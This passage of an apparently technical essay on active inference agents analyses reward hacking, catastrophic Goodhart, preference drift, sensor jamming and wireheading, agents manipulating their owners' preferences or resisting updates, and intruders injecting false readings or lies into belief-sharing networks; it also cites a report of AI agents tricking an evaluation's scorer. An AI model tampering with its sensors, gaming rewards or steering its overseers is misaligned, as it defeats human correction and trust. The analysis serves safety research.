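In 999 cases out of a thousand, the new policy writes as the original did. In the remaining case, its output exploits an enormous error in the reward. If true value has a light tail, average quality ends up no better than before training, however high the measured reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They don't claim that training must find such a policy. With an ordinary penalty on divergence,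 they think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow, possibly along with true value. They are more worried about training that holds divergence to a fixed limit, because a model that already scores highly could then gain less by writing better than by making its rare exploits more extreme.

The result also bears on the claim that agents are safer if they settle for good enough. Kwa and colleagues consider an agent that chooses at random among all options whose measured reward exceeds a threshold, which they suggest as a model of satisficing. If the error is independent of true value and has a much heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the expected true value approaches that of an option picked without any threshold. The outcome is much better with well-behaved errors. For example, if true value and error are independent and follow the same normal distribution with mean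 zero, the expected true value is half the measured reward.

To find out which case is more realistic, the researchers tested two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized, on 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the results looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best of these 1 per cent of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward, which makes this a very inefficient way to hack the reward. The models were fairly small by 2024 standards, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs.

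Selecting for reward can fail to improve quality even when the reward model's errors have light tails, if those errors depend on quality. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model is exact except for texts within one standard deviation of average quality. For those texts, its errors average zero but vary twice as widely as quality itself. The highest scores then go almost entirely to these middling texts, and selecting harder for reward brings expected quality back to average. Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably depend on quality, and conclude that the penalty can't by itself explain why training on human feedback has worked.

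Risk in active inference is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, like the penalty in language model training that keeps the new model close to an old one with tolerable behaviour. But risk doesn't offer the same protection, because minimising it draws the agent towards its preference prior. If that prior is wrong, reducing the divergence makes the agent's behaviour conform more closely to the error.

The prior does offer some protection when the possible outcomes are discrete. No probability exceeds one, so no log preference can exceed zero, which caps the value of any outcome. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. A reward that is heavy-tailed under the original model can't be converted into a target distribution by the formula in the section on language models, because the total Z would be infinite. This favours preference priors, although a reward designer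 can get the same protection by capping the reward. A cap has a drawback in both cases. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a trading agent with clipped profits would have no reason to care whether a large loss became a ruinous one.

The ceiling limits how much an error can be worth, but it doesn't add anything the designer left out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies agents whose objective covers only some of the things people care about when resources are limited. One example is a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four quantities can't add up to more than 100. The designers tell the system to raise only the first two.

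Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two quantities at 7, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards its objective, the total first rises to 20, when all four quantities are 5, and then falls to 14.1, with revenue and engagement at about 7.07 and the others at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever such a system settles, it has driven everything outside its objective to the lowest possible level. They also give the conditions under which the loss has no limit, one of which is that the neglected quantities can fall far enough.

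Their theorem assumes that more of each listed quantity is always better according to the objective. A preference prior can instead peak at a particular value. If it peaked where revenue and engagement were both 5, the agent would have no reason to push either of them further, and the community would keep most of what it had. Aiming for a target instead of a maximum works well here because the designer chose 5. A prior that peaked at 7 would do nearly as much damage as the maximiser, and to work out that the target should be 5, the designer must already have known a good deal about the two quantities that the prior leaves out.

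### Preferences learned by counting

A designer may choose the wrong preferred probabilities, so one alternative is to let the agent learn them from experience. *Active inference*, the 2019 comparison with reinforcement learning, presents preference learning as a way to do without a reward signal from the environment. Usually, the agent keeps a count for each outcome, adds to it whenever the outcome occurs, and uses each outcome's share of the total as its preferred probability. The counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which expresses uncertainty about a set of probabilities.

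Suppose the heating controller starts with tallies of 9 for "warm" and 1 for "cold", so its preferred probability of warmth is 0.9. A power failure then leaves the room cold for 30 mornings, and the preference falls to 9/40, or 0.225. When the power returns, leaving the heating off has a risk of 0.015 nats, compared with 0.744 for the old heater and 1.492 for the new one. The agent now prefers a mostly cold room, so it leaves the heating off. The room is then warm three mornings in ten, and the preference settles towards 0.3, where leaving the heating off has no risk.

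The change happens well before 30 mornings have passed. After seven, the preference has fallen to 0.53 and leaving the heating off already scores better than either heater. The preference can also drift without a power cut. In ordinary use the old heater warms the room four mornings in five, which pulls the preference from 0.9 down to 0.8, and the controller then rates an unreliable heater as perfect.

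In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of learning in two simulated worlds. They first trained and froze each agent's model of its world. The agents then started with equal tallies for everything and learned only their preferences.

The researchers first tested agents in a frozen lake world, a grid of safe tiles, holes and a goal, with the reward removed. They ran the agents for 50 episodes and sometimes rearranged the map. When the map stayed the same, agents that learned preferences over hidden states kept to a small part of the lake and grew steadily more confident in their preference for it. When the map changed every 20 steps, they roamed much more widely. When it changed at every step, they learned to prefer two places and headed straight for one or the other regardless of the map. Other agents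 learned preferences over types of reward signal, and these leaned towards neutral tiles because such tiles covered much of the map.

In the second world, a small three-dimensional room with coloured floor tiles, agents learned to prefer looking at the grey walls, and those that started beside a wall stayed there. Sajid and colleagues attribute this partly to how quickly the agents accumulated preferences for walls and partly to how few situations the room offered. They also mention that the agents could predict the room well, so a good world model contributed to the useless preference for walls.

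The heating controller abandoned its assigned goal, but these agents had never been given one. The experiments do show that the counting rule favours whatever the agent meets most often. That may be a fair guide to what an animal needs in a suitable niche, but it isn't for a machine that spends much of its day facing a wall.

Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that without a specified reward, designers lose their one clear way to tell the agent what to do, which would make the method unsuitable for an autonomous vehicle, for instance. If it were used there, they say, people would have to supervise the agent while it acquired precise preferences. They also warn that a poor world model could lead to learned preferences that don't match what the agent observes.

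### When the states themselves change

In agents that do structure learning, a preference can drift even if its numerical values stay the same, because a preference over hidden states only has meaning relative to the agent's current list of states.

Suppose the controller has two states, warm and cold, and assigns warm a preferred probability of 0.9. It then learns that distinguishing comfortable warm rooms from stifling ones helps it predict the thermometer reading, so it splits the warm state in two. The 0.9 must now be divided between the new states, but the designer never considered how.

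An equal split would give 0.45 to each kind of warm room. A plan that made the room comfortable on 90 per cent of mornings and never stifling would have a risk of 0.624 nats, while one that made it comfortable on 45 per cent of mornings and stifling on another 45 per cent would have zero risk. The controller would therefore start to overheat the room on purpose, even though the total preference for warmth would still be what the designer set.

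The agent could instead divide the 0.9 between the two kinds of warm room in whatever proportions each plan is forecast to produce. The split then adds nothing to the risk, and the controller behaves as it did before. This preserves the old preference, which gave no weight to whether the air was breathable. The owner always cared about that, but the old model had no way to express it, so a controller that discovers the distinction should probably ask the owner about it.

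Merging states causes the reverse problem. If the controller learned that a warm room and a warm thermometer nearly always went together, it might represent them as one state to keep its model simple. Its preference for a warm room would then become a preference for either. A preference over readings avoids both problems, because "warm" on the display stays the same reading however the agent reorganises its states. But it brings back the problem of an agent that prefers a warm reading whether or not the room is warm.

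### People whose preferences shift

An agent that learns its preferences from people can still face these problems, because what people want also changes, and the agent may be part of the reason. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that most work on alignment wrongly treats human preferences as fixed targets. Drawing on psychology and economics, they describe preferences as layered, from momentary wants to lasting values, and as partly created by the situations in which people express them. For example, they cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing the posts people saw shifted the emotions they expressed.

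The problem is acute for an agent that measures harm as surprisal under a person's own model, as Da Costa and colleagues propose, because the agent can reduce measured harm by changing either the world or the model. The driver in the earlier example hates traffic jams and gives them a preferred probability of 0.05, so a jam has a surprisal of 3.00 nats. Persuading him to be more relaxed about jams may well be easier for the robot than clearing the road. If his preferred probability rises to 0.5, the surprisal of the same jam falls to 0.69 nats, although the traffic is unchanged.

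Whether the robot has helped him depends on which preference counts. He is still stuck in something he hates if judged by what he wanted before, but much better off if judged by what he wants now. Kanwal and Tran credit Carroll and colleagues with showing that existing training methods each resolve this question differently, often implicitly. For example, methods that learn from demonstrations favour early preferences, while methods that ask for feedback afterwards favour later ones. Carroll and colleagues also considered a cautious rule that accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every preference the person might have. Because doing nothing always meets this standard, a machine that followed the rule would often do nothing.

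Kanwal and Tran propose to accept that influence will happen and to constrain it. They track the person's preferences θ and beliefs b alongside the state of the world, and let the agent's actions affect all three. The agent should improve the person's well-being over time, subject to five constraints:

- Different layers of the person's preferences should not come into lasting conflict.
- The person should endorse what happened when they look back on it.
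- The agent should change the person's preferences only within set limits.
- The agent should not make the person's factual errors worse.
- When the agent is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

The third constraint is the most relevant here. It compares the average preferences expected under the agent's policy π with those expected under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = distance between E_π[θ_t] and E_π₀[θ_t]

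The total of Δ over time must stay below a budget B, and Δ must stay below a limit δ at every step.

The idea is sensible, but the formula needs work. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on how fast the person's preferences change, but the formula limits how far they may ever be from the baseline. If δ is 0.1 and the driver's preferred probability of a jam would otherwise have stayed at 0.05, the robot may never move it above 0.15, even over 20 years and with his full approval. The budget has a similar effect because a lasting change of any size uses some of it at every step. An assistant that got someone interested in music would eventually use up its budget. The formula can also miss large effects because it compares averages. If a robot was equally likely to make the driver more or less tolerant of jams by the same amount, the average could stay the same and the formula would show no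 influence.

Someone also has to choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran say that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when a person's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, because leaving things alone may be the worse choice. They offer the framework as a starting point, leave the distances, limits and baselines to later research, and report no experiments.

### Freezing, doubting and correcting the prior

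The simplest protection against drift is to freeze the preference prior. The controller would then still prefer a warm room after any number of cold mornings. But freezing doesn't correct a prior that was wrong to begin with, and it holds only the numbers constant, so the agent could still redefine the states they refer to. It also gives the agent a lasting reason to resist improvements to the prior, like the controller in the previous section that foresaw its owner resetting it.

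The designer of a counting agent can make its preference anything from fixed to easily changed by adjusting the size of the starting tallies. In the table, each correction from the owner counts as one observation of "cold".

| Starting tallies (warm, cold) | Preference for "warm" after 30 cold mornings | Cold mornings until leaving the heating off scores best | Corrections needed to lower the preference to 0.5 |
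|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 1 | 0.225 | 7 | 8 |
| 90, 10 | 0.692 | 63 | 80 |
| 900, 100 | 0.874 | 622 | 800 |

Larger tallies reduce the effects of bad luck and of the owner's corrections on the preference by the same proportion. No setting makes the agent both hard to mislead and easy to correct, because the tallies record a cold room the same way whether or not the owner wants one.

The obvious improvement is for the agent to treat the owner's preference as unknown and learn about it from what the owner says and does, while cold mornings affect only its beliefs about the room. Uncertainty about the preference then gives the agent a reason to consult people. Suppose the controller thinks the room is equally likely to be a living room, where the preferred probability of warmth is 0.9, or a cold store, where it is 0.1. If it can't ask, its best plan is to leave the heating off, with an average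 risk of 0.593 nats over the two possibilities. If it can ask and get a truthful answer, it will use the old heater in a living room and no heating in a cold store, and the average risk falls to 0.099 nats. It should therefore ask whenever the question adds less than 0.49 nats.

The incentive to ask fades as the agent learns. Once the controller is 99 per cent sure that it is heating a living room, asking saves only 0.012 nats, so it will soon stop asking. That is reasonable if it has learned the right thing. But an agent can also become certain by giving too much weight to a few careless remarks, and it would then ignore its owner as confidently as an agent with a frozen prior. The right answer may also be missing from the options the agent considers. If the owner keeps tropical plants and wants the room stifling, a controller that considers only living rooms and cold stores can never learn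 this, though it might become very sure of one of the two.

If the agent can't be relied on to ask, people can step in without being asked. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argue for this, and show that in their model a person who keeps updating the objective as conditions change can gain value even under pessimistic assumptions about how the machine behaves. In the recommendation example, someone who noticed diversity and well-being falling below 5 could add them to the objective before the losses outweighed the gains. This requires somebody to measure well-being, which was the hardest quantity to measure. The damage must also be gradual, because a later correction can't undo irreversible harm.

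Corrections also need enough weight to change the agent's preferences. If each one counted as much as 100 observations, eight would be enough to lower the preference to 0.5, even for the largest tallies in the table. Eight mistaken corrections, or eight from someone who had stolen the owner's password, would have the same effect. A designer can require two people to agree or make large changes take effect slowly, but both safeguards also delay good corrections.

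Separating the owner's corrections from the weather stops the prior from drifting with the weather, but the prior still depends on the owner, whom the agent may be able to influence.

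## Manipulation of observations by the agent or by others

The owner's corrections reach the agent as observations, just as the thermometer's readings do. An agent that wants certain observations can change the part of the world it observes, or it can change what reaches its sensors. Other people can also change what reaches its sensors, for their own purposes.

### Jamming the thermometer

Suppose the heating controller now has only the old heater, which leaves the room warm with probability 0.8. The controller has also learned that it can jam the thermometer at "warm". If it jams the thermometer, it leaves the heating off, and the room is warm with probability 0.3. The table gives the expected free energy, in nats, of using the heater and of jamming the thermometer, assuming the thermometer is exact until the controller jams it.

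| What the preference is about, and its strength | Run the old heater | Jam the thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| A "warm" reading, 0.9 | 0.044 | 0.105 |
| A "warm" reading, 0.99 | 0.429 | 0.010 |
| A warm room, 0.9 | 0.044 | 1.033 |
| A warm room, 0.99 | 0.429 | 2.616 |

When the preference is about the thermometer reading, the controller runs the heater if the preference is set to 0.9 and jams the thermometer if it is set to 0.99, with the switch at about 0.924. Designers had good reason to sharpen preferences in the earlier examples, where loose ones led the controller to choose an unreliable heater and the warehouse robot to tolerate injuries. Here a sharper preference makes things worse, because a jammed thermometer produces the preferred reading more reliably than a heater that sometimes fails. Even at 0.9, the controller favours the heater only slightly, and one that sampled its plans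 in proportion to exp(−G) would jam the thermometer on 48 per cent of nights.

The ambiguity term does not prevent this. A stuck thermometer always gives the same reading, whether the room is warm or cold, so it has zero ambiguity even though it is useless. The robot built on Asimov's laws has the same weakness, because a sensor stuck at "no harm" would also have zero ambiguity.

At a preference strength of 0.9, the controller runs the heater instead of jamming the thermometer because its planner rewards expected information. Running the heater adds 0.500 nats for what the controller will learn in the morning, and it would learn nothing from a jammed thermometer. At 0.99 this bonus is too small to prevent jamming, and the weight on information in Kouw's planner would have to rise from 1 to about 1.84 for the controller to choose the heater again. This protection is also odd because it depends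 on the heater being unreliable. If the heater always worked, running it would tie with jamming at any strength of preference, and a mild preference for low electricity bills would then be enough to make the controller jam the thermometer.

### The delusion box

AI researchers studied this problem in other kinds of agent well before they studied it in active inference agents. Many of them call it wireheading, after experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres through electrodes. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and its environment and replaces the agent's observations with whatever the agent programs it to show. They asked which of four idealised agents would use it.

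A reward maximiser sets the box to show the highest possible reward, which Ring and Orseau fix at 1. If its average reward without the box is r̄, it will do this once its probability that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. For an agent that averages 0.5 without the box, this threshold is two-thirds. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations uses the box if that is quicker than reaching the goal, and an agent that wants to predict its observations makes the box produce a predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because the box hides the world it wants to learn about. Ring and Orseau argue for most of this without rigorous proof, and the agents are too powerful for anyone to build.

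An active inference agent with preferences over readings is partly a goal-seeker and partly a knowledge-seeker. Its log preferences draw it towards the box and its information gain draws it away, which is why the controller's choice depended on how sharp its preference was. The result for knowledge-seekers therefore gives some support for including the information term, but it applies only to agents that seek nothing except knowledge, which would be unsuitable for a task such as heating a room.

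Active inference is usually summarized as the theory that agents act to make their observations less surprising, which sounds more like a description of an agent that only wants to predict its observations. Kiefer describes a powerful text predictor that learns to take control of resources so that it receives only easily predictable inputs. "In polite circles," he adds in a footnote, "this is called 'active inference'." That description fits an agent with no preferences beyond its forecasts. After running the heater, such an agent would expect an average surprisal of 0.500 nats from a working thermometer and none from a jammed one. A preference prior changes which predictable readings the agent wants, so it would no longer want a thermometer stuck at "cold", but it could still want one stuck at "warm".

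Encoding preferences as a prior limits the incentive to manipulate observations, because risk can't fall below zero. Jamming can reduce the controller's risk by at most the risk of its best plan without jamming, so the incentive is small when that plan already works well and greatest when the task is hard. Rewards can create a much larger incentive. In *AIXIjs*, a software demonstration from 2017, an agent in a grid world can step on a tile that lets it alter its own sensors, after which every observation shows a reward of about 10¹⁶, far more than it could get by leaving them alone.

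The other feature is that the thermometer reading is both what the controller prefers and its evidence about the room, so a controller that jams the thermometer can no longer tell how warm the room is. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, note that an agent has less reason to tamper with observations that it also needs for planning. Many designers remove this protection by using a benchmark's reward signal as the preferred observation, because the agent can then fake the reward and still observe everything else.

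*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents involved in hacking the AI company Hugging Face, which are not active inference agents, had spent days trying to trick an evaluation's scorer into accepting cheats. Greenblatt carried out the investigation with two investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

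### A picture of a cup

People presumably face the same temptation if their brains work as the theory describes. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an AI safety podcast interview, Filan asked about someone who predicts that they will soon see their hand holding a cup. In front of them are a cup and a picture of their hand holding that cup. Looking at the picture would reduce the prediction error, so it is unclear why the theory would have them reach for the cup.

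Kulveit, who leads a research group on the alignment of complex systems, replied that such convincing pictures are rare and that a static one probably wouldn't fit the rest of the person's model. He drew a comparison to the rubber hand experiments, in which an experimenter touches a visible rubber hand and the person's own hidden hand at the same time. Because sight and touch agree, people begin to treat the rubber hand as theirs and react when someone threatens it with a knife. He thought that people might fall into wireheading traps more often if good illusions were easier to make.

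His answer suggests giving the controller several sensors that have to agree. Suppose it has two thermometers and a preferred probability of 0.99 that both show "warm" and 0.0099 that both show "cold", with the remaining 0.0001 split equally between the two ways of disagreeing. Jamming one thermometer now has a risk of 6.32 nats, compared with 0.431 for running the heater and 0.010 for jamming both. The second thermometer is therefore a good safeguard only while the controller can't reach it.

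*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) similarly concludes that an agent must neither control its reward signal nor be able to gain control of it. This is easier to ensure for a thermostat than for an agent that can move around a building, write software or persuade a caretaker to move a thermometer.

### Preferring a warm room to a warm reading

Another remedy, shown in the lower half of the table, is to give the controller a preference about the room's temperature and none about the thermometer's reading. With a preference of 0.99 for a warm room, jamming the thermometer has a risk of 2.62 nats and scores much worse than running the heater. Sharpening the preference now makes tampering score worse, even though the controller still predicts that a jammed thermometer would show "warm".

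In answer to Ring and Orseau, *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposed that agents in general first infer a model of their environment from their actions and observations, then calculate utility from the states of that model. As an example, Hibbard cares whether his dogs are happy. They are out of sight, and he judges from his model of the kitchen that they are resting, so a film of happy dogs would not satisfy him.

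Hibbard also worked through a small example in which the environment has three hidden yes-or-no variables. They run through a repeating seven-step cycle, with a 1 per cent chance at each step of going off course. The agent normally observes two of the variables and gets its utility from matching the third. It can override both observations with values of its own, but Hibbard shows that it won't, because without fresh observations its estimate of the third variable would gradually become unreliable and its expected utility would fall.

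He acknowledges that examples don't prove the result for a broad class of agents. He also notes that in a perfectly predictable environment, an agent that had learned the model would no longer need its observations. It would then have no reason to protect its sensors or to tamper with them.

The argument carries over to active inference only in part. Hibbard's agent values its sensors because it expects to choose later actions based on what they show. A standard active inference agent scores fixed sequences of actions, so it doesn't count that benefit. Its score also includes the ambiguity term, which can give it a reason to jam a sensor even when its preference is about the room. Suppose the thermometer is right nine times in ten, which makes its ambiguity 0.325 nats. With the preference for a warm room at 0.99, running the heater without jamming the thermometer scores 0.754. Doing both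 scores 0.429, because a stuck reading has no ambiguity. The controller prefers the lower score, so it would heat the room and disable the instrument that shows whether the heating has worked.

A designer could prevent this by using a planner that accounts for how later choices will depend on later readings, or by dropping the ambiguity term for sensors that the agent can alter. Moving the preference from readings to rooms isn't enough to prevent it.

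### When the agent misunderstands the jam

A preference about the room also protects against jamming only if the agent models the jam correctly. A controller that models the thermometer as always exact can explain a run of "warm" readings after jamming only by inferring that jamming heats the room. It then assigns a probability of 1 to a warm room after jamming, so jamming has a risk of 0.010 nats, the same as when the preference was about the reading.

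The controller switches from the heater to jamming once it is more than about 71 per cent sure of the mistaken belief that jamming heats the room. If it is undecided between that belief and the belief that jamming only fixes the display, it puts the chance of a warm room after jamming at 0.65 and still prefers the heater.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short defence of Hibbard's approach, accepts that the agent needs an accurate model but argues that an inaccurate one causes simpler and worse failures anyway. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This is true, but that mistake would be discovered at once. Both explanations of the jam predict a "warm" reading every morning, so the controller can't tell which is right while the thermometer stays jammed. It has to release the jam and look.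 The agent in Hibbard's example learns what its override does by letting go, because the cycle has usually moved on to where it would have been without the interference. An agent satisfied with its readings has little reason to run that test.

In a small agent's model, designers can correctly specify how the thermometer's readings depend on the temperature. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) describes preferences over hidden states as particularly convenient when the designer knows some aspects of the environment and has encoded them in the transition probabilities. Hibbard, however, wanted his method to work for agents that learn their own models. The designer would supply a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and the agent would search its learned model for something that matched. If it matched the description to John Smith's medical records instead of his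 body, its nominal preference over states would in effect be a preference over readings.

### Which remedies for reward tampering carry over

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tampering that closely match the dangers in active inference. An agent can tamper with its reward function, as the controller would if it rewrote its preference prior. It can also tamper with the information the reward function receives, as the controller does when it jams the thermometer. In their example of the second kind, an agent earns reward for diamonds that appear in a goal area. It can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, walk to the goal area and collect the full reward without moving any diamonds.

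Under one definition, a change to an agent's observations counts as tampering only if it takes the relationship between those observations and the relevant facts outside the range the designer intended. The restriction is needed because an agent also changes what it sees through ordinary actions, such as turning its head. Under this definition, no formula can identify tampering until someone has decided which changes are acceptable.

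One of their remedies makes the reward depend on the whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed way of acting reliably does the task, a reward function can reward only that behaviour, and so never reward tampering. They admit that it would usually be easier to program the behaviour directly. The nearest equivalent in active inference is a preference over actions as well as readings. If the designer gives "I jammed the thermometer" a preferred probability of 0.001, jamming adds a penalty of 6.9 nats, far more than the 0.419 nats it saves on one night. But if one jam lasts and the designer penalises only the act itself, the total saving exceeds the penalty on the seventeenth night. The penalty also wouldn't stop the controller from warming the thermometer with a lamp, unless the designer had anticipated that and penalised it too.

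Their other remedy, which they credit to Hibbard, makes the reward depend on the agent's beliefs about the state of the world. An active inference agent with a preference over states already works like this, since its risk term compares its forecast of the states with the preferred distribution. The conditions that Everitt and colleagues give for the remedy therefore apply to this agent too. The observations must sometimes reveal whether the agent has done the task, and whatever assigns the reward must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly.

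The second condition can fail when the agent learns. Suppose the controller stores its belief as a pair of numbers, the first for "warm" and the second for "cold", and its preference as 0.99 and 0.01 in the same order. If an update to its model put "cold" first and nobody reordered the preference to match, the controller would begin to prefer a cold room. A controller that planned ahead for such changes might resist any update to its model, even one that improved its forecasts. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent has no incentive to resist if it plans as though its present model will stay in use, provided that the reward function is fixed and nothing outside the agent responds to its model directly. Such a controller would accept the update and then cool the room. Planning this way therefore makes the agent easier to correct, but people still have to check that its preferences refer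 to the right states.

Everitt and colleagues derive these results about incentives from diagrams of what can influence what. Such diagrams can show that an agent has no reason to tamper, but not that it would succeed at its task.

### Tampering with the owner

An agent that learns its preferences from people can also tamper with those people. Everitt and colleagues call this feedback tampering. In one of their examples, an agent receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and finds that it can write its own. The robot that talked a driver into tolerating traffic jams was doing something similar.

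They suggest that the agent should pursue the preferences it predicts the person would have expressed if the agent had followed some safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. Under that rule, the robot would keep assigning a jam the driver's original preferred probability of 0.05, whatever it later persuaded him to say, so it would gain nothing by persuading him.

To follow the rule, the agent must have learned enough about people to predict how they would have behaved in circumstances that never arose. The rule can also lead the agent to ignore a real change of mind. If the driver took up audiobooks at the robot's suggestion and came to enjoy the delay, the robot would disregard his new preference because he would never have developed it under the safe policy. The agent also still has a reason to find out more about what people want, and its methods can be harmful. Everitt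 and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

### Wishful perception

Some critics suspect that an agent with preferences stored as beliefs doesn't need to tamper with anything, because its preferences will distort what it perceives. Kulveit thinks that human brains do this to some degree. He suggests that someone who hopes to meet a friend may more easily mistake a stranger's face for the friend's, and that many well-known biases may arise because people have difficulty separating wishes from expectations. Engineered agents can avoid this by keeping the forecast separate from the target, as Champion and colleagues recommend, and by calculating information gain from the forecast alone. Such an agent perceives without bias, but it can still tamper with its observations. A controller that has jammed its thermometer still believes that the room is probably cold, but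 if its preference is about the reading, that belief gives it no reason to act.

### False readings from outside

A preference about the real state of the room protects against the controller's own tampering because the controller knows what it did to the thermometer. It doesn't help when someone else tampers, and may make the controller act more decisively on the false data.

Suppose an intruder wants the heating off and can send false readings. The controller estimates the old heater's reliability by counting, starting with the equivalent of eight successes and two failures. Each morning, after the controller runs the heater, the intruder makes the thermometer show "cold". After 17 such mornings, the controller estimates that the heater works 8 times in 27, slightly less often than the room is warm with no heating, so it stops using the heater. The intruder can then stop sending false readings,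 because the false belief keeps the controller from testing the heater, just as its earlier mistake kept it from testing the new one.

A more careful model would allow for false data. The controller might consider that an intruder is sending "cold" every morning, or that the heater has broken and the room is warm only three mornings in ten. Ten cold readings in a row favour the intruder over the broken heater by about 35 to 1. But an intruder who sent "cold" on a random seven mornings in ten would produce the same pattern of readings as a broken heater. The controller would need other evidence to tell the two apart, such as a second thermometer or a conversation with the owner.

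A sudden rise in surprisal, which the agent already tracks, is a natural sign that something is wrong with a sensor, and it will catch clumsy interference. But an intruder who knows the agent's model can stay below any alarm threshold by sending readings that are probable under the model. An open model makes the agent easier to supervise, but it also helps the intruder.

### A lie in a network that shares beliefs

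Agents that share beliefs rely on each other's messages as they do on their own sensors, so an intruder can mislead the group by controlling only one agent. Suppose two honest robots are looking for a pallet that is in bay A. They start with even odds, and each takes one camera reading that favours bay A by 4 to 1, so their combined evidence favours bay A by 16 to 1. A third robot, controlled by an intruder, announces odds of 99 to 1 for bay B.

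After the first exchange of messages, each honest robot has odds of about 6 to 1 for bay B. If they then treat each other's posteriors as new evidence, as the honest agents in the echo chambers did, the odds rise to 38 to 1 after the second exchange and almost 1,500 to 1 after the third. By then the honest robots have counted the intruder's single message four times. They have also counted their own evidence four times, but repetition strengthens whichever conclusion was ahead after the first exchange. If the intruder's false claim had been only 9 to 1, the honest robots' evidence would have outweighed it in the first exchange, and the later exchanges would have strengthened their belief in the correct bay.

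Likelihood sharing, in which robots report only what their latest observation shows, keeps the odds at 6 to 1 because the lie counts only once, but the lie still wins. The honest robots could do better by reducing the intruder's 99 to 1 claim to 4 to 1, since one look from a camera that favours the truth by 4 to 1 can't produce stronger evidence than that. Bay A would then be ahead again, and the intruder would have to report three false looks to win.

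### Weighing messages by trust

An agent can also include the sender's honesty in its model. Say that it gives a probability t to the sender being honest, and assumes that a dishonest sender would say "bay B" wherever the pallet was. A claim that would be worth 99 to 1 from an honest sender then has a weight of

(0.99t + 1 − t) / (0.01t + 1 − t)

With t = 0.9, this is about 9 to 1, so the evidence of 16 to 1 for bay A outweighs it. The discount is large because a dishonest sender would send the same message whatever the facts. However confident the claim is, its weight can't exceed 1/(1 − t), which is 10 to 1 here. Repeating the claim can't raise the weight above that limit, as long as the receiver treats honesty as a lasting fact about the sender rather than assessing each message afresh.

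This seems the best defence, because it limits the damage from any one source without requiring the receiver to detect the lie. The simulations of belief sharing by Friston's and Çatal's groups included no dishonest agents, so they don't show how well it would work in a running network. Even in theory, an intruder could get around it in several ways.

An intruder can gain influence by appearing as several senders. Five false identities, each with t = 0.9, could together carry a weight of up to 100,000 to 1 if the receiver thought them independent. An intruder can also build a record of honesty before it deceives. If the receiver estimates honesty by Laplace's rule, a sender that has been truthful 98 times out of 98 has an estimated honesty of 0.99, and its next message can count for up to 100 to 1. Agents that choose their sources by expected information gain would also consult this sender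 before the others.

The intruder can also spread the lie through honest agents. Suppose it claims odds of 99 to 1 to three honest robots that have no evidence of their own, and each discounts the claim to about 9 to 1. All three then send their posteriors to a fourth robot, which has never heard from the intruder, trusts the three completely and has no reason to doubt them. If it treats their messages as independent, it multiplies their odds and arrives at about 750 to 1 for bay B, even though each of the three was suitably cautious.

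To avoid this, the fourth robot would have to know that all three beliefs came from the same message. In the protocol in the white paper by Friston and colleagues, each message identifies its source, but here the named sources would be the three honest robots. The messages would have to carry a record of the evidence behind each belief, and the robots would need a way to check that nobody had altered it. People who took part would have to supply such records too, although they often can't remember where they heard something.
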